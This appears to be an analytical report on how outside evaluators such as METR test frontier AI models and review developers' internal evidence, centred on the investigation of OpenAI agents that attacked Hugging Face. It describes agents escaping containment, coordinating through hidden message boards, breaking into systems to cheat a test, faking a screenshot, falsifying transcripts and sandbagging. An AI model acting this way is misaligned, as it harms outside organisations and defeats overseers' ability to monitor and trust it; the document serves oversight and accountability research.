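METR received Sol's final checkpoint, but evaluators often have to test an earlier one. For its test of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. If a developer keeps training a model after the testers receive it, the later training may remove a fault they found or introduce a new one. The testers can't tell unless they get the later version too.

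Models also change after release. OpenAI writes that it is "continually iterating" on its models. It says the figures for older models in its system card may differ slightly from the launch figures because it measured recent snapshots. In August 2026 it published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which contains another assessment of capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If the update changed Sol itself, METR's June results describe a model that customers no longer use.

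Even the same checkpoint can behave differently in a different setting. METR believes that the wording of its instructions and the software around a model can affect how often the model cheats. A developer's own researchers may give a model more powerful tools, longer tasks and access to private code, and may use it with fewer safeguards than customers get. They may also have been using it for weeks before any outsider saw it. The UK institute simulated a company to make its tests more like this internal use, but its testers had to guess what work inside a developer looks like.

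A developer could reduce the problem with little effort by telling evaluators exactly which checkpoint they had tested, listing what changed before release, and letting them repeat a few tests on the final version. Doing the same for internal use would be harder, because many versions may be running at once, with different tools and permissions.

### Models that recognise a test

There is now good evidence that models can tell a test from real use. AISI found that all four Claude models could reliably distinguish its scenarios from records of real use when asked to. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment and described the model's awareness of its situation as substantial.

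A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a test close to useless. Ivanov reports that Apollo said it could not properly evaluate Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because the model's test awareness was so strong. In a March review of Anthropic's internal evidence on the same model, METR (2026) warned that test awareness might have weakened the company's own alignment assessment. That assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more to find. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low.

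Evaluators often measure awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from Sol, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI's system card cautions against taking the drop as good news. A model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, in which case the count would fall while awareness stayed the same or rose. The UK institute avoids this problem by asking models directly, but this measures only whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it had already been thinking about that or whether this changed what it did.

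When a model knows it is being tested, its good behaviour becomes hard to interpret, but testers still learn something if it cheats or sabotages. Apollo found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperforms, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities can also be misleading.

METR regards Sol's open cheating as somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour and would therefore probably also detect something worse. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. But if both more and less misbehaviour can be a bad sign, the number of incidents is informative only if someone knows how good the monitoring is. METR accepts this, and writes that a traditional pre-release test cannot check the monitoring because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

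### Which incidents a test could reveal

Pre-release tests are best at finding dangerous capabilities, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can. How much a success shows still depends on the test conditions. AISI tested Mythos Preview's hacking abilities on simulated networks with no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, since the testers may not have found the right prompts or tools. In its first year, the institute admitted it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be drawing out the most a model can do.

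The table below applies these limits to four types of incident. It assumes that, as in the tests above, the evaluator can query the model but can't read the company's logs.

| Type of incident | Could a pre-release test reveal it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Event in training, such as a model breaking out of its test environment | Rarely | The finished model may still have the same tendency, but later training may also have removed it. Either way, the test does not show that the event took place. |
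| Misbehaviour in internal use, such as an agent concealing its mistakes | Only indirectly | A simulation may provoke similar behaviour. Only the developer's logs and staff can confirm that it happened, as with the incidents OpenAI shared with METR. |
| Security breach, such as the theft of a model or an agent's intrusion into another company | Almost never | Theft leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If an agent carried out the breach, a test may show that it has the skill, but not that it used it. |
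| Dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws | Often | Success is direct evidence. Failure may be due to safeguards, too little time, poor prompts or sandbagging. |

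## What evaluators learn from a company's own evidence

Some outside evaluators study a developer's own evidence as well as its models. The developer lets them read unredacted internal reports and interview staff, answers their written questions, and supplies data from its own systems. This evidence also covers training and internal use, which pre-release tests mostly miss.

METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It has also studied the pace of research at Anthropic and the risks from AI agents that four large developers use internally.

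### The first review of a risk report

In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting its successors' training data. It based its argument on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

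METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic supplied. METR received the unredacted draft and the planned redactions, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early Opus 4 checkpoint.

METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, which listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. One assumption that only Anthropic could confirm was that nobody had observed the model trying to distort its test results at any point in training,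 and that monitoring able to detect this had been running.

The answers led METR to ask about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots of the model and how Anthropic had dealt with it, and Anthropic supplied evidence. METR also asked how much pressure training had put on the model's chain of thought. This matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic had first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that this may have been wrong, and revised parts of its report.

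METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was over hidden reasoning. It thought Opus 4 might pursue simple misaligned goals almost by instinct, without putting them into words that a monitor could read. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final one listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two drafts, so the review also improved the report.

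METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and share them with reviewers, so that its claims of having found nothing worrying would be more convincing.

### Disagreements in 2026

The next review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revision it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

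METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before it automated that research completely.

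METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Such evidence takes months of public use to build up. For a model that a company uses only internally, a reviewer may have little besides the company's report. The February report also relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out.

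METR published two reviews of the next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). For the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. The second, on automated research, drew on much more evidence because METR was studying the pace of research at Anthropic at the same time.

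The second review centered on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

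The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

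METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, judged in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but understated how close the company might be to its own threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed. Catching this kind of understatement is probably the clearest benefit of showing an outsider the unredacted text.

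### Measuring the pace of research at Anthropic

METR published its study of research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026, the same day as that review. METR examined whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and most of the relevant evidence was about models that the public could not use.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the scores covered both released and unreleased models. METR did not test the unreleased models itself and, according to Brinsa, did not ask to. It learned when each model became available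 to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as the others.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

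Based on all the evidence, most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

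In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

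### The four-company pilot

A review of a single company's risk report starts from that company's own argument. In early 2026, METR instead ran a pilot assessment that let it gather examples of unintended model behaviour from several companies at once. It had already planned to begin tracking such behaviour over time (METR, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March.

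METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was making progress.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
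4. METR wrote a single public report, which the companies had no right to approve, though they could ask for redactions or quietly leave the pilot before that stage.

METR assessed companies rather than individual models in this pilot, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release schedules.

The main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. METR ran its own tests and combined the results with what the companies had told it. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in a newsletter that calls for Congress to require such assessments, quotes some of the companies' answers. Google reported using AI in "almost all work that involves writing code". Agents often had permissions similar to those of human employees, and METR knew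 of no company with strict requirements for people to oversee what the agents did.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that within months such deployments would become substantially harder to stop. METR staff have also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

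### Where the 44 incidents came from

The public report documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly went beyond what their users intended, deceived them, or both. In one, an agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had finished its task. In another, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and then widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspiciously precise.

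According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the 44 incidents came from three sources: public documents such as system cards, private reports from the companies to METR, and METR's own tests, in which agents had cheated. The progress report does not break the total down by source. Only the companies' private reports revealed events that outsiders could not have learned about otherwise, so the number of such events is smaller than 44 and could be much smaller.

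Even so, the pilot is direct evidence that an outside evaluator can make internal incidents public. Companies told METR about misbehaviour that they had not published, and METR described it in a public report. The information also reached a US Senate subcommittee, where METR's president testified on 30 September about the Hugging Face attack and patterns of agent misbehaviour across the industry (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But the companies had to detect each incident, decide to tell METR about it and agree to its publication, so the pilot does not show what would happen if a company wanted to keep an incident secret.

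The public also learned less about individual companies than it might have. METR writes that it tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment, because its work depends on good relationships with developers. These compromises may have helped persuade four competitors to take part, but they make the report less useful to a regulator who wants to know which company has the worst problem.

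A company can discover an incident while preparing evidence for an outside evaluator. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, an omission the company noticed in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

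Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR had not detected the fourth incident, and it might well have stayed unknown if Anthropic hadn't been gathering records to share. A company that expects an outsider to read its records has a reason to check them more carefully.

### Relying on good faith

The same case shows the main weakness of this kind of access. For at least a week or two, Anthropic wrongly believed that it had searched all the relevant transcripts. If METR had asked during that time whether there had been other such incidents, an honest employee could have answered no. A dishonest company could give the same answer, and a reviewer who saw only the files the company had chosen would have trouble telling an honest mistake from a lie.

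METR has some ways of checking a company's answers. In its 2025 review, it asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to Anthropic employees, who might notice a false answer. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the official answers. Anthropic posted a call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time of publication. Although it noticed no substantial inconsistencies, a single interview is a very weak check on a company with hundreds of researchers.

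METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power the company had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. When METR asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic said it had received no reports of failures to follow its safety policy in connection with sabotage risks, and METR had to take the company's word for this. Even if accurate, that answer would not cover failures that employees were too afraid to report.

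The correction about training pressure shows that persistent questions can uncover mistakes, and that Anthropic was willing to report a finding that weakened its own case. But Anthropic found the mistake itself, in records that METR could not search. If the company had repeated its first answer, METR would probably have accepted it.

The 2026 assessment drew on a far broader base of evidence, but METR still depended on what Anthropic would provide, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, and that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the dropped check, but it could not disclose gaps it was unaware of.

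Close contact also creates conflicts of interest. One team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. That problem is harder to fix than one person's conflict, because it applies to every evaluator that needs a developer's permission to return.

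An evaluator that can search a company's records needs to trust the company less. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on developers to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks this would require: complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and tools for searching the training data. With these, an evaluator could look for events nobody had told it about, which it cannot do by reading a risk report. It would still need a way to check that the logs were complete, and Anthropic's first scan shows that even the company may not know whether they are.

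## What investigators were shown after the Hugging Face attack

The day after METR called for independent investigations of this kind, it agreed with OpenAI to carry one out. Between 29 July and 16 August 2026, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They saw far more than they would have seen in a pre-release test, but OpenAI decided which questions they could ask and which weeks they could examine.

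### Who noticed the attack, and when

The attack began while OpenAI was running a routine test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a service meant only to supply them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

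Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When it announced the attack three days later, it had gone to law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

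OpenAI discovered its role in the attack while investigating another incident. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents in a separate run were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff who followed up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside platform. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's evidence also contained OpenAI's Artifactory address. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

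Its public account then grew over five weeks. OpenAI first disclosed the agents' message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The same presentation revealed that agents had compromised Artifactory and caused an outage there days before the attack (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes the slides). On 26 August, OpenAI's technical report gave a fuller account of the warnings its staff had received:

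- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

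OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and writes that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. If an outside evaluator had asked those leaders whether agents were communicating in secret, the leaders could have honestly said no. The people to ask were the team that had seen the board in May and the responders who had found it in June.

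No published account suggests that any outside evaluator or government institute knew about OpenAI's role before 21 July. On 6 July, OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about a flaw in JFrog's software. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack. The White House was monitoring the incident after OpenAI's announcement, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, but this does not show it had any earlier warning.

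METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day that, according to OpenAI, agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory. There is no indication that the material OpenAI shared for that evaluation covered the message boards, which agents had been using since May.

### The terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. As usual, METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

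1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them, or never intend to release them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

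OpenAI asked for the last question, and METR answered yes. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. METR could not examine the other obvious explanation, the agents' training. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR could not follow this up because it was out of scope. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained the main model.

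OpenAI then disclosed in its own report, which METR did not see before publication, that some of the agents had trained while an unintended message board and internet access were available through Artifactory. This is an important clue to why the agents looked for a message board again in July, but no outsider has published a check of OpenAI's claim about the training.

OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's data supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later, which is probably why Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

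These dates make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face alone. They exclude much of what an outsider would want to know about OpenAI. The agreement left out:

- the message boards that agents had used in training since May;
- the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, including the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of a cluster of its computers;
- whether agents had attacked other targets for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face;
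- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its plans to prevent a repeat.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. In this case, the investigators could study the models' behaviour but not OpenAI's procedures, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the alerts of May, June and July.

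METR had the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and in response METR corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. METR admits that it worried companies might stop inviting investigators and that this affected its judgement in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

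### How much of the evidence METR saw

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and the complete main board, which held some 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files. The complete board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, on 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

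On 3 August METR asked OpenAI for a wider set of data to help it check whether it had seen all the relevant activity. It also offered to continue without the data, provided it could explain the limitation in its report. OpenAI chose that option because reconstructing all the data would have taken substantial extra time.

METR measured the gap during its second visit, on 5 and 6 August. It randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. It found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

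OpenAI then collected a fuller set of transcripts and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August. It had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This time it used a simpler rule and included ExploitGym runs by the two models from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, and METR reviewed about 1,300 in all. METR took another 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent in its data. It estimates that its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week.

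The additional transcripts changed the findings. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during the last visit. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, in at least 96 cases. The falsified passages that METR found were small and easy to spot. But if the investigation had ended after two days as planned, METR would have reported on less than a third of the activity without knowing that some of its evidence was false.

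METR's right to disclose the limits of its data probably helped it get more. OpenAI could see from the second draft that METR would have to say in the published report that it had seen only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI responded by providing nearly all of it. OpenAI may simply have wanted a better report, but an evaluator that could not publish the limits of its data would have had a weaker case for getting more.

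### What METR found, and how far to trust it

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without being disqualified. The Decoder had earlier reported, based on OpenAI's initial account, that they broke in to steal solutions to the test.

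Agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined it anyway. METR also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. OpenAI therefore could not have relied on its agents to report each other.

The first of three reasons for caution about these results is that the investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. Sol produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously. METR did not catch Sol lying but cannot rule it out.

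Using another developer's model would have avoided the most obvious conflict. In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of METR's report, readers asked whether OpenAI had forbidden this or the investigators had decided it was not worth the trouble. The report does not settle the question. Using a competitor's model would have meant sending the competitor some of OpenAI's most confidential data, but the investigators might have been able to avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights at OpenAI's offices.

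METR also could not use the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing how the model would behave in a similar situation.

Finally, agents may have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, they had gained administrator access to systems running Artifactory. METR considers it unlikely that they changed much, because the agents it studied had failed to delete messages and had little reason to try. METR could not check this because it did not have the necessary transcripts from 19 July.

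### Compared with a full investigation

In its July proposal, METR said a thorough investigation of an incident should establish what the agents did and whether they would have gone further, then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower investigations could provide basic facts sooner. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder reported it, with the access it had at OpenAI.

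| What METR proposed in July | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incident took place | A little over 90% of activity on the main message board for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
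| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what effect they had | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

METR therefore had nearly all the information it wanted about what the agents did, but almost none that could explain why they were disposed to do it. By its own standard, this was a narrow first investigation, and its title calls it "brief".

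Other people soon found evidence outside its scope. Researchers discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to a letter of 9 September from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the researchers found that the agents had used the site to communicate, shared ways around their restrictions, and may have tried to impersonate the site's administrators. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and cut off access. Others reported signs that agents had used more websites.

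This does not contradict METR's estimate that channels outside Artifactory carried only a small minority of the communication relevant to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI researchers had also told METR that their models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR could mention this, but investigating it was out of scope. The posts were on a public website, so people with no special access could read them without OpenAI's permission and add something important to what the invited investigators had reported.

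### Whether the investigation was independent

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credited OpenAI with inviting outsiders and described the three investigators as among the most respected in their field. They objected that a company with a great deal at stake had chosen both the investigators and the evidence. They accepted that there could be legitimate reasons for the limits, but thought OpenAI should not have been the one to set them.

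One commenter on LessWrong went further and argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR again if it disliked the result. The commenter added that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. The commenter also pointed to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require similar investigations of serious AI incidents.

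Another commenter thought that once the investigators realised the agents had begun to coordinate before the period in scope, METR should have asked to include the earlier events and withdrawn if OpenAI said no. OpenAI had already announced the investigation, so METR had some bargaining power. The argument is reasonable, but withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account, without the finding about the agents' motives or the measurement of how much evidence was missing. METR had disclosed the limits prominently, so readers could take them into account.

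In a summary that Greenblatt posted on Redwood's website, METR and Redwood call OpenAI's sharing of staff time and transcripts "an excellent precedent". METR also describes OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming. But Cotra wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies choosing to bring in investigators or share data.

OpenAI's answers to the criticism are mostly the reasons it gave METR at the time: the dates matched the attack, the main model was closed to everyone, and fuller data would take longer to assemble. OpenAI also confirmed that METR had only 30% of the activity and then supplied the rest, which a company trying to hide the extent of the attack would be unlikely to do. METR's account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July is therefore fairly trustworthy. The criticism is much stronger when applied to the choice of questions. METR's silence about May, or about OpenAI's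 response to its own alerts, is not evidence that nothing else went wrong.

### Questions from Congress and later agreements

To fill some of these gaps, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August to ask for more information about their recent security failures. Both companies replied with some information, but Casar's office complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been as transparent as the members demanded.

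Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI more specific questions. He requested a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and of every website they had used to coordinate. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked whether the company had refused METR and Redwood any information, why it had limited the dates, and whether it had given them data on the German website. He asked for answers by 24 September. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and a single senator's letter does not oblige a company to reply.

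On 16 November, OpenAI widened its arrangements with outside evaluators by announcing a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Goodfire and Transluce develop tools for understanding AI models. Safeguards and monitoring had both been out of scope in August. The announcement sets out procedures for agreeing the scope, resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. But Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

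Anthropic agreed to a METR investigation in September 2026. Anthropic's own first search for incidents had missed a case. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that an investigator at Anthropic should check early whether the transcripts it receives are complete, and should secure the right to publish the result.

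## What private evaluators agree to keep confidential

A private evaluator's right to publish comes from its agreement with the developer. The two usually start with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which the evaluator promises not to reveal what the developer shows it. Other terms may let the developer read a report before publication, approve it, remove passages from it or leave the project.

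Developers have good reasons to want such terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The terms also protect privacy, since transcripts may contain customers' conversations and interview notes may identify employees. But an incident that only the company knows about is also non-public information, so the clause that protects a training method also covers a break-in by an AI agent unless the agreement makes an exception for incidents.

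### Keeping the model and the developer secret

The most basic promise is not to reveal that a test is taking place. A competitor that knew METR had a new model from OpenAI could guess that a release was near and release its own model sooner. But the promise also rules out any warning that would identify the company or the model.

METR has strict internal secrecy rules, which it described as they stood on 17 February 2026. It sorts information about models, funding, policy work and relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation may know what a non-public model can do, which company made it and when the evaluation will take place, and only they can see what the model writes. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even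 when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

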